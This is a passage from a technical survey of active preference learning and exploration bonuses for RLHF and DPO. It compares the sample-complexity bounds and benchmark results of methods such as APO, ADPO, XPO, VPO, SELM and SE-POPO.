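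Zhan and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, multiplied by powers of the trajectory length and of the bounds on features and weights. The inverse curvature $\kappa$ depends on the reward range of whole trajectories, so ten steps worth up to 1 each allow a gap of 10 and a $\kappa$ of 22,000. They therefore also analysed comparisons between single actions, where the bound depends on how much one action can matter instead of on the total reward. A drawback of planning without labels is that the learner has no information about the reward, so it can't identify which of its planned comparisons are saturated.

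### Choosing the prompt and the responses

Two groups applied this kind of uncertainty measure to language models, where the learner can choose the prompt as well as the responses. In their theorems, both groups defined a policy's suboptimality as its largest shortfall in reward on any prompt, which is a stricter standard than the average shortfall.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, reduce comparisons to the problem of evaluating one response at a time. They estimate each response's Borda score, the probability that it beats a response drawn uniformly at random, along with upper and lower confidence limits. For each prompt, they subtract the highest lower limit among the responses from the highest upper limit. They pick the prompt with the largest difference, where the value of the best response is least certain.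 They then compare the response with the highest upper limit to one chosen at random.

If the reward is linear in $d$ features, the suboptimality after $T$ labels is at most of order $L_1 d\log T/\sqrt{T}$. The constant $L_1$ limits how much a difference in reward can shrink when it is converted to a difference in Borda score. For the logistic curve, $\kappa$ is always large enough to serve as $L_1$. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats the bound as linear in $\kappa$. On this reading, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows as $\kappa^2$.

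Das and colleagues made two objections to the method. The first is that its proof requires the reward and the Borda score to be simple functions of the same features, but the Borda score averages many logistic curves and is generally not linear when the reward is. Mehta and colleagues acknowledged that this requirement goes beyond the standard assumption, and found no sign of a problem in numerical checks on random reward functions. The second, more practical objection is that almost any sensible answer beats a random opponent, so the label provides little information, as with the weak response W in the earlier example. For language models, Mehta and colleagues drew the opponent from the reference model instead of sampling uniformly, because a random string of tokens is trivially distinguishable from natural language. This helps until the policy becomes much better than the reference model.

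The algorithm of Das and colleagues, called APO, chooses both responses by their uncertainty. It searches all prompts and pairs of responses for the largest $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$, where

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i \sigma'(z_i^\top\hat\theta)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

This is the covariance matrix with each past comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic curve at its estimated gap, so a comparison with a nearly certain outcome no longer counts as much as a near-tie. The suboptimality after $T$ labels is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, up to logarithms and powers of the bound on $\theta^\star$, so the learner needs about $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a reward range of 10, that is 220 million labels, compared with nearly five trillion for a bound with $\kappa^2$ in place of $\kappa$. The number of labels still grows exponentially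 with the reward range. Das and colleagues believed that a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ in the suboptimality was unavoidable for a guarantee about rewards instead of win probabilities.

The selection rule may cause part of the remaining cost, because it weights past comparisons by their slope but does not weight the candidate by its own. Suppose two pairs differ in the same direction, the first ten times as much as the second, with reward gaps of 10 and 1. The rule selects the first pair because its uncertainty score is ten times as high, but a label on the second would add 43 times as much to $H$.

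APO came with an argument that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. Take $N$ prompts with two responses each. On all but one of them, the better response differs from the worse by $z = (1, 0)$. On the exceptional prompt, the difference is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ give every prompt the same reward gap, $\alpha/2$. A learner that draws $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, will probably never see the exceptional one. If it doesn't, and every label favours the better response, the maximum-likelihood estimate (limited to length $\alpha$) is $(\alpha, 0)$. This estimate picks the better response on the ordinary prompts but the worse one on the exceptional prompt.

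With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with probability at least 98% and lowers the reward on that prompt by 9.2. An active learner would avoid it easily. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the $V^{-1}$ norm (with $\lambda = 1$) is 0.71 for the ordinary prompts and 0.94 for the exceptional one, so the learner selects the exceptional prompt next. If both labels favour the better response, the estimate equals the true weights.

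The example is limited evidence against uniform sampling. All 100 labels have to agree, so the construction makes the reward gap grow with the logarithm of $N$, until annotators almost never choose the worse response. Uniform sampling fails by the worst-prompt standard, but the loss falls on one prompt in 10,000 and averages less than 0.001, which a developer who cares about average quality would hardly notice. The argument is stronger where rare prompts matter most, as with requests for medical advice in an unusual case.

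### Asking only when the model is unsure

A learner can also decide whether to request a label as each prompt arrives. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, proposed APPO, an algorithm that requests a label only if $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$. Each request enlarges $V$, so the requests eventually stop. In the example with two features, with no initial data and $\Gamma = 0.2$, the learner would request labels for 24 unit comparisons on correctness and 24 on brevity, and then no more, however many prompts arrived.

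The guarantee bounds the number of labels at order $d^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ and the regret at order $d^2/\Delta_{\min}$, regardless of the number of rounds. Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best response and any worse one, and the learner has to know it in advance to set the threshold. This condition is demanding for a language model, because some of the millions of possible answers will be only slightly worse than the best, which makes the bound very large. The stated bound also omits $\kappa$. In the proof, the threshold $\Gamma$ is proportional to the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and the number of labels is proportional to $1/\Gamma^2$, so the full count contains $\kappa^2$. APPO, like the method of Mehta and colleagues, draws one of the two responses uniformly at random.

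ADPO, the practical version, measures uncertainty differently. It uses the reward implicit in the DPO policy and requests a label if the estimated gap between the two responses is below 1.5, which means that neither response has more than an 82% predicted chance of winning. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its text and its experiments with other thresholds fit only this reading.) For the remaining pairs, ADPO trains on a pseudo-label, the winner that the model predicts. Ji and colleagues noted that the theory for APPO doesn't cover this version. A small estimated gap can mean either that the model has too little information about the two responses or that they are equally good.

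In the same month, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues recommended the opposite in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). Their procedure generates two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, labels the 128 pairs with the largest estimated gap, retrains the model and repeats. An optional first step keeps only high-entropy prompts, where the model's responses vary most. The method has no theoretical guarantee. Its rationale is that confident predictions that turn out wrong produce the largest DPO updates.

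Whether it makes sense to select pairs with a large estimated reward gap depends on how often confident predictions are wrong. A label that contradicts an estimated gap of 3 gets a training weight of 0.95, but if the model is well calibrated, this happens only 5% of the time, and the average weight for such pairs is 0.09. A near-tie gets about 0.5 whichever response the label favors. The rule makes more sense early in training, when the implicit reward reflects few labels and its confidence means little. Muldrew and colleagues found many confidently wrong predictions among the pairs the rule selected. But even if half of the confident predictions were wrong, the average weight would only equal that of a near-tie, so the size of the updates does not fully explain why the rule worked. Another reason may be that pairs with a large estimated gap differ more in content.

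### What the experiments measured

All four groups tested their methods on language models of at most 8 billion parameters, and none collected new human labels for these tests.

| Method | Models trained | Source of the labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Higher win rates than random selection, mostly late in training |
| APO | GPT-2, gemma-2b | A sentiment classifier; an existing dialogue dataset | 250 selected labels beat 2,000 random ones on film reviews |
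| ADPO | A 7-billion-parameter model | An existing dataset of 62,000 pairs | Slightly higher average score with 32,000 labels than DPO with 62,000 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-2 (774M), Pythia (805M) | GPT-4 | 512 selected labels matched 768 random ones on film reviews |

APO's largest saving, eightfold, came on the easiest task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier supplied the preferences, and the saving was measured by the reward model's accuracy. A policy trained on 500 selected pairs also beat one trained on 2,000 random pairs in 60% of comparisons. For the dialogue task, Das and colleagues built a training set to show the importance of selection. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to sort the available pairs by reward difference, and raised the share of near-ties from 43% to 56%. APO again won 60% of comparisons, with both policies trained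 on 2,000 labels. It is unclear how much APO would have gained on the original mixture.

Stopping ordinary DPO early would have achieved most of ADPO's halving of labels, according to results in the same paper. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 57.29 before preference training, 58.66 after DPO on all 62,000 labels, and 59.01 after ADPO on 32,000. But DPO had already reached 58.60 after its first 35,700 labels, with no rule for choosing them. ADPO's higher average than full DPO came entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where it scored 45.5 against full DPO's 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and full DPO 62.0.

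The pseudo-labels mattered more than the selection. When Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs instead of pseudo-labelling them, the score fell to between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly below ordinary DPO with fewer labels. Relying too heavily on pseudo-labels also hurt performance. At a threshold of 1.0, the method requested only 16,000 labels, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 27.9% before preference training to 20.4% after it.

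Muldrew and colleagues repeated each experiment with nine random seeds, which makes their smaller gains easier to trust. On film reviews, the large-gap rule raised the win rate over the original model from 76% to 82% with 256 labels, but only from 88% to 90% with 768. On Reddit posts, the model trained with this rule beat human-written summaries 60% of the time with 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection. Ranking prompts by entropy alone gave no consistent benefit. The procedure saved labels but needed more computation, because it generated responses to 16 to 31 prompts for every pair it labelled and retrained the model from its starting point after each batch.

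The evidence from Mehta and colleagues is thinner. In the revised version of their paper, they report that their methods can improve performance by over 13% relative to the baselines, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because training was too expensive to repeat many times.

Labelling in batches makes all of these rules less effective. In the example with two features, every pair that differs by one unit in brevity starts with an uncertainty of 1. A learner that selects the 100 highest-scoring pairs at once may request 100 labels on brevity, although ten would have cut the uncertainty to 0.30. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addressed this by adding a term to the score that favours prompts unlike those already selected. The paper described large batches as unavoidable, because annotators work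 in parallel and updating a language model after every label is too expensive.

The experiments did not settle whether a limited labelling budget should be spent on near-ties or on pairs with large estimated gaps. ADPO favoured near-ties, choosing among tens of thousands of existing pairs. Muldrew and colleagues favoured large gaps, choosing among freshly generated responses, but they used a few hundred labels and models a tenth the size of ADPO's. ActiveDPO and other rules from 2025 and 2026 score pairs in other ways.

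## Exploration bonuses for language models and the exponential bounds of 2024

A rule for choosing comparisons can only choose among responses that some policy has generated. If the policy gives the best response to a prompt a probability of one in a million, a set of 1,000 candidates will include that response about once in 1,000 attempts, however well the rule chooses among them.

Xie and colleagues use a small case of this to prove that online DPO can fail. One response has reward 1, the other has reward ½, and the reference model produces the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it nearly always compares the worse response with itself. The loss on such a pair is the same under every policy, so training can leave the policy unchanged. At $\beta = 0.02$, the better response has a probability of 0.2%, and 1,000 candidates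 would include it 86% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, its probability is about 4 in a million, and 1,000 candidates would include it only 0.4% of the time. To find a response this rare, the learner has to change the policy that generates the candidates.

### Optimism without confidence intervals

Bandit algorithms find neglected options through optimism, which means acting on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that is still compatible with the data. Either the estimate is right and the reward is high, or it is wrong and the outcome helps to correct it. The usual method computes an upper confidence limit for each option, as Mehta and colleagues did. That works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but confidence intervals for large neural networks are extremely difficult to construct, as Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) note in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*.

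In late May 2024, three groups independently proposed methods that need no intervals: XPO, by Xie and colleagues; VPO, by Mei and colleagues; and SELM, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, introduced. All three bias the reward estimate itself, an idea that the VPO paper traces to work on control by Kumar and Becker in 1982. With $\ell(r)$ for the maximum-likelihood loss on the comparisons so far, their common objective is

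$$\min_r\; \ell(r) - \alpha J^\star(r).$$

Here $J^\star(r)$ is the highest value of expected reward minus the KL penalty that any policy could achieve if $r$ were the true reward. The term $\alpha J^\star(r)$ is the reward-based bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

For example, suppose annotators' comparisons have established that response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, and no one has ever compared response C. The reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and $\beta = 0.5$. With B's reward fixed at 0, one candidate reward function assigns C a reward of 0 and another assigns it 3. Both fit the labels equally well, so maximum likelihood can't separate them. The best achievable value is 0.72 under the first function and 1.05 under the second, so the bonus selects the second. The optimal policy under the second function produces C 49% of the time,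 compared with 0.2% under the first, so annotators soon see C.

If C is no better than B, comparisons of C with A reveal the mistake. Each comparison raises the optimistic function's loss by an average of 1.0 relative to the other function's, while its advantage from the bonus stays at $0.34\alpha$. Reversing the choice takes one typical comparison when $\alpha = 1$ and about 33 when $\alpha = 100$.

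### From the bonus to one extra term in DPO

Calculating the bonus directly would take far too much compute, because each candidate reward function would need its own reinforcement-learning run to find $J^\star(r)$. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learner could also increase the bonus without limit by adding a constant to every reward.

Mei and colleagues close the loophole by fixing the level of the rewards. They choose a calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, which supplies baseline responses, and consider only reward functions that give those responses an average reward of zero. The rest follows from the closed-form solution for the policy $\pi_r$ that is optimal under $r$. Rearranged, it reads

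$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

Averaged over responses from $\pi_r$ and over prompts, the left side is $J^\star(r)$. The right side does not depend on $y$, so an average over any other source of responses gives the same value. If that source is $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, the reward term averages to zero and leaves

$$J^\star(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

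In the example above, B is the baseline. The optimistic reward function lowers B's probability from 49% to 6.0%, and $-0.5\log(0.060/0.49) = 1.05$, which matches the value already found.

With this expression in the objective, and the policy standing in for the reward as in DPO, the learner solves

$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

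The first part is the DPO loss, and the second encourages exploration by lowering the probability of the baseline responses. This works because the probabilities must sum to one, and the DPO loss constrains only the ratios between responses that annotators have compared. If B becomes less likely and the ratio of A to B stays fixed, A becomes less likely too, and the freed probability goes to C.

For a real language model, C stands for all the text that nobody has compared, most of which is nonsense. The extra term does not direct probability towards good text. The method relies on the network to generalise from the comparisons in its training data, and on a limit to how far the policy moves from the reference model. Without that limit, the objective may have no minimum, because reducing the probabilities of A and B towards zero at a fixed ratio keeps lowering the extra term and leaves the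 DPO loss unchanged.

### XPO and its guarantee

XPO, short for exploratory preference optimization, uses the reference model as the baseline. Each round has three steps:

1. For a new prompt $x_t$, the current policy generates a response $y_t$ and the reference model generates a response $y'_t$.
2. An annotator marks the better one, and the pair joins the dataset.
3. The next policy minimises, over a class $\Pi$ of allowed policies, the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus $\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(y'_i\mid x_i)$.

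After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest KL-regularized reward, which a developer can estimate on validation data. The bonus requires no extra responses, because it reuses the one the reference model generated for each pair.

XPO draws the second response from the reference model, whereas online DPO draws both from the current policy. According to Xie and colleagues, when $\beta$ is small, drawing both responses from the current policy can leave exploration stuck even if the reference model produces good responses often enough. Their proof also works when the second response comes from any other fixed sampler.

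The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry labels and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The class $\Pi$ must contain the optimal regularized policy. Every policy in $\Pi$ must also have an implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, which limits how far the policy can move from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For policies built from a bounded reward function, $V_{\max}$ is about the size of $R_{\max}$.

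The difficulty of exploration enters through a number called the coverability coefficient. Let $d^\pi(x,y)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ comes up and policy $\pi$ answers it with $y$. Then

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\; \sup_{x,y}\; \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \frac{d^\pi(x,y)}{\mu(x,y)}.$$

The distribution $\mu$ is chosen with full knowledge of the policy class and is the best single source of data for the whole class. If $C_{\mathrm{cov}} = 10$, then $\mu$ produces each response at least a tenth as often as any policy in the class does. With one prompt and two responses, the coefficient is at most 2.

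The learner does not need to know $\mu$, and the reference model does not need to resemble it. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration grow with the largest probability ratio between a policy in the class and the reference model. In the example where online DPO fails, this ratio is about 270,000 at $\beta = 0.01$, while the coverability coefficient is at most 2.

Nobody can compute the coefficient for a real language model. In the worst case it equals the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the policies in the class overlap heavily. For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, Xie and colleagues replace the coefficient with a quantity of order $d$.

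The main theorem states that, with a suitable $\alpha$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

Here $J_\beta$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the policy that maximises it, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The bound improves on the one for online DPO because it has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. However, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $T$ to grow with the square of everything outside the root, so the number of labels is proportional to $e^{4R_{\max}}$. The paper omits this factor when it summarises the rate. The factor is 55 for a reward range of 1, nearly 500 million for a range of 5, and about $2\times10^{17}$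 for a range of 10.

With ten linear features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a reward range of 10, the XPO bound is about $2\times10^{23}$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the same conditions, Das and colleagues' bound for APO is 220 million, though it uses a different measure of suboptimality. XPO's advantages over APO are that it covers policies with no linear structure and needs only a small change to the DPO loss.

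### Where the exponential factor enters

The proof starts by splitting the shortfall of the policy $\pi_t$ into two parts. With $\hat r_t = \beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for its implicit reward,

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi_t) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_t(y') - \log\pi^\star_\beta(y')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\substack{y\sim\pi_t\\ y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\big[\hat\Delta_t - \Delta\big],$$

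where $\hat\Delta_t = \hat r_t(y) - \hat r_t(y')$ is the estimated reward gap between the two responses, $\Delta$ is the true one, and the prompt is left out for brevity. The first part is positive if the policy gives the reference model's responses more probability than the optimal policy would, which means that it is not optimistic enough. The bonus penalises the same quantity. The second part is the amount by which the policy overestimates the reward gap between its own response and the reference model's.

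Bounding the second part takes three steps. First, the proof moves from the gap error on the newest policy's responses to the squared gap error on past comparisons, which came from earlier policies. Coverability allows this because it limits how often a new policy can produce responses that earlier policies hardly ever produced. Second, maximum likelihood theory bounds the error in the predicted win probabilities on those comparisons, and the total grows only with $\log|\Pi|$. No factor so far is exponential in the reward range.

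The last step converts errors in win probability into errors in reward. For a true gap within $\pm R_{\max}$ and an estimated gap within $\pm V_{\max}$, a lemma gives

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \;\le\; 8\,(R_{\max}+V_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,\big|\sigma(\hat\Delta) - \sigma(\Delta)\big|.$$

The lemma divides by the slope of the logistic curve, the same step that produces $\kappa$, but it also holds for large errors. If the estimated gap is at most $2R_{\max}$, the lemma uses the slope at $2R_{\max}$, which is roughly $e^{-2R_{\max}}$. If the gap is larger, the two win probabilities differ by an amount of order $e^{-R_{\max}}$.

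The exponent is larger than necessary. With the cut-off at $R_{\max}+1$ instead of $2R_{\max}$, the same argument gives $e^{R_{\max}}$. The proof also does not account for labels becoming less noisy as the gap grows. Making both changes would reduce the number of labels from order $e^{4R_{\max}}$ to order $e^{R_{\max}}$, which matches the dependence in APO's bound.

Part of the exponential comes from the algorithm, so a tighter proof could not remove it entirely. The version of XPO in the theorem compares every new response with one from the reference model, and this comparison may be as uninformative as one with the weak response W in the earlier example.

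In a footnote, Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees contain it. They give no lower bound to show that it is intrinsic. Chen and colleagues report that the XPO paper conjectured that the dependence might be unavoidable, and elsewhere they credit it with raising the question as an open problem. The version of 30 May 2024 does neither, and its suggestions for future work do not mention the reward range. Das and colleagues come closer to a conjecture when they say they believe $\sqrt\kappa$ is unavoidable. It remained open whether an online learner could avoid the exponential dependence by choosing better opponents.

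### How VPO and SELM differ

VPO leaves the choice of baseline open, and Mei and colleagues interpret the other two methods as particular choices of baseline. Online VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Reversing the sign of the bonus turns the same formula into a method for fixed datasets. It then favours reward functions that predict low rewards and raises the probability of the baseline responses, which guards against responses that score well only because nobody has tested them.

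The online guarantee is narrower than XPO's. It covers rewards that are linear in $d$ features of length at most 1, with weights of length at most $C$, so the reward range is $2C$. The regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$e^{\,2C + C/\beta}\,\sqrt{c\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithms, where $c$ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy and the reference model. For a reward range of 2, the exponential factor is about 160,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{44}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The corresponding factor in XPO's bound is 55 for any $\beta$. VPO's bound is therefore weakest where $\beta$ is small, which is also where passive exploration fails.

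Mei and colleagues tested online VPO on a simulated problem with ten responses whose rewards lay between 0 and 1, a range so narrow that saturation hardly matters. Averaged over 50 runs, a well-chosen $\alpha$ lowered the regret in the long run but raised it slightly in the first 100 rounds. They also trained language models online on TL;DR, a summarization task, and report improvements over baselines.

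SELM starts from a slightly different bonus, the largest reward advantage over the reference model that a policy could achieve. Subtracting the reference model's reward removes the loophole of inflated rewards, and the derivation ends with the same extra term as XPO. The first version of the paper had no guarantee. The second added one that follows XPO's proof, with regret of order $\sqrt{d\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,T\log|\Pi|}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the problem. (The theorem's parameter settings contain $e^{4R_{\max}}$, so the printed exponent may be too small.)

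The $R_{\max}$ in this bound limits $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})|$, which is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$, not the reward itself. If implicit rewards reach 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this $R_{\max}$ is 10. Through $R_{\max}$, the bound therefore has the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ that XPO avoids.

### Using the bonus in practice

The extra term takes little computation. It averages over responses from a fixed baseline, so a developer can generate them before training and never has to sample from the policy during optimization. If the sampler changes from round to round, the general version of XPO may need new responses from it each round. The objective is harder to minimize because, for small $\beta$, it is not convex even for simple linear policies, so gradient descent may not reach the best solution that the theorem assumes.

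Choosing $\alpha$ is mostly guesswork. XPO's theorem sets it in proportion to

$$\frac{\beta}{(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)}},$$

which contains two quantities that nobody can compute for a language model, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and the true reward range. The formula also makes the bonus exponentially weak when the range is large. Because of saturation, even a modest bonus could otherwise keep an inflated estimate alive for a very long time.

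Xie and colleagues used $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ in the first of three iterations, half that in the second, and zero in the third. At the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability has magnitude 0.05, which is 5,000 times the weight of the bonus. They also clipped the log-ratio in the bonus at ±500 for stability. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ for SELM and found that $\alpha = 0.0001$ gave almost the same results as ordinary iterative DPO, while a large $\alpha$ could make the model too optimistic to learn well.

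Both implementations depart from the algorithms in the theorems. For XPO, the current policy generated both responses, which the same paper warns against, and the bonus lowered the probability of those responses instead of responses from the reference model. SELM generated one new response per prompt and ranked it with the two already in the UltraFeedback dataset. It then trained on the best and worst of the three, with the bonus applied to the new response, and used the resulting model as the reference for the next iteration.

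### Gains on chat benchmarks

Both groups compared their method with iterative DPO run in the same set-up but without the bonus. Language models supplied the labels in place of people. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language-model judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. They are adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

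| Method | Starting model | Before training | Iterative DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.01 | 22.19 | 24.25 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 33.17 | 34.67 |

The SELM paper measures its gains of 16.24 and 11.75 points against the starting models. Iterative DPO alone gains 14.18 and 10.25 points, which leaves about 2.1 and 1.5 for the exploration bonus. With Llama-3, iterative DPO had reached 33.91 after its second iteration, so stopping it there would have halved the difference between it and SELM. Zhang and colleagues tuned the other training settings for iterative DPO and then reused them for SELM, so the baseline was not weak.

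XPO's advantage is also about 2 points, and Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change the win rates by 3 to 4 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO 24.9. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the starting model scored 73.5%, while iterative DPO finished at 72.9% and XPO at 76.0%. After the first iteration, when the bonus was strongest, XPO was behind on all three benchmarks. This fits the idea that exploration lowers performance at first, but differences of this size could also be noise.

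Developers can also explore without a bonus by generating more responses. Other researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Flow-Final from the same starting point by generating eight responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. It scored 31.70 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, better than XPO on one benchmark and worse on the other. XPO used a quarter as many generated responses, so the labelling model had fewer to judge.

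## Preference-based exploration and the polynomial bound of 2025

XPO can find responses that passive exploration misses, but its theorem covers only comparisons with a fixed sampler, such as the reference model, and these become uninformative as the policy improves. In February 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization). Its inner routine, POPO, learns to beat a fixed sampler. An outer loop runs POPO several times, using the policy from each run as the sampler for the next. The researchers proved that the number of labels SE-POPO needs grows polynomially with the reward range, whereas earlier bounds for online RLHF had grown exponentially.

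### A bonus for winning

POPO collects comparisons as XPO does, with one response from the current policy and one from the sampler $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$. After each label, it looks for the reward function that solves

$$\max_r\; -\ell(r) + \alpha\, G(r), \qquad G(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_r,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

POPO's next policy is $\pi_r$, which maximizes the reward function $r$ minus the KL penalty. The preference-based bonus $G(r)$ is the rate at which $\pi_r$ would beat the sampler if $r$ were the true reward. It replaces $J^\star(r)$, the highest achievable reward, in the objective that XPO, VPO and SELM share. After $T$ rounds, POPO returns one of its policies at random.

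In the earlier example with three responses, annotators had established that A is 1 better than B, and nobody had compared C. With the reference model as the sampler, B's reward fixed at 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the two kinds of bonus have these values before multiplication by $\alpha$:

| Reward assigned to C | Reward-based bonus | Preference-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
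| 10 | 7.70 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 17.70 | 0.995 |

Both bonuses are larger for an optimistic guess about C's reward, so both lead the policy to try C. They differ when the guess is very high. C beats A and B almost every time whether its reward is 10 or 20, so labels would hardly help a learner tell those two values apart. The reward-based bonus still grows by 10 between those two rows, while the preference-based bonus grows by less than 0.0001.

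As in DPO, the policy can stand in for the reward function, which turns the objective into the DPO loss with one extra term:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The extra term needs new responses from the policy throughout training, although nobody has to label them. Chen and colleagues found this too slow, and when they tried to estimate the term by reweighting the sampler's responses, the results were very poor. They therefore removed the new response $y$ from the bonus and kept only

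$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This changes little when $\beta$ is small. The response with the highest reward under $r$ is at least as probable under $\pi_r$ as under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities therefore lies between 0 and $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and multiplying it by a small $\beta$ brings it close to 0. Chen and colleagues prove that the two versions of the bonus differ by at most $\beta/2$ times the KL divergence between the best policy under $r$ and the reference model.

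The simplified bonus works much like XPO's, by lowering the probability of the sampler's responses, but it applies a logistic function to the log-ratio. The gradient of XPO's term with respect to a response's log-probability is constant, however unlikely the response has become, whereas POPO's shrinks to 18% of its initial size by the time the response's implicit reward has fallen to −3.

### Why preference regret escapes the slope

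POPO's guarantee limits its preference regret against the sampler. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{d\,T\,\log\frac{T}{d}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \beta\, T\, C_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is its size, and $d$ is the number of features in which the win probabilities are linear. $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model. For small $\beta$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors, and neither $\kappa$ nor $R_{\max}$ appears in the bound.

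The proof splits each round's loss into three parts. The first is a lack of optimism, the amount by which the optimal regularized policy's true win rate exceeds the one that POPO predicts for its own policy. POPO preferred its reward function $r_t$ to the true one, so $r_t$ must make up for any such shortfall by fitting the labels better. The shortfall is therefore at most $(\ell(r^\star)-\ell(r_t))/\alpha$. By maximum likelihood theory, this is at most

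$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta} - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,S_t,$$

where $S_t$ adds up the squared errors of $r_t$ in predicting win probabilities on the pairs of earlier rounds.

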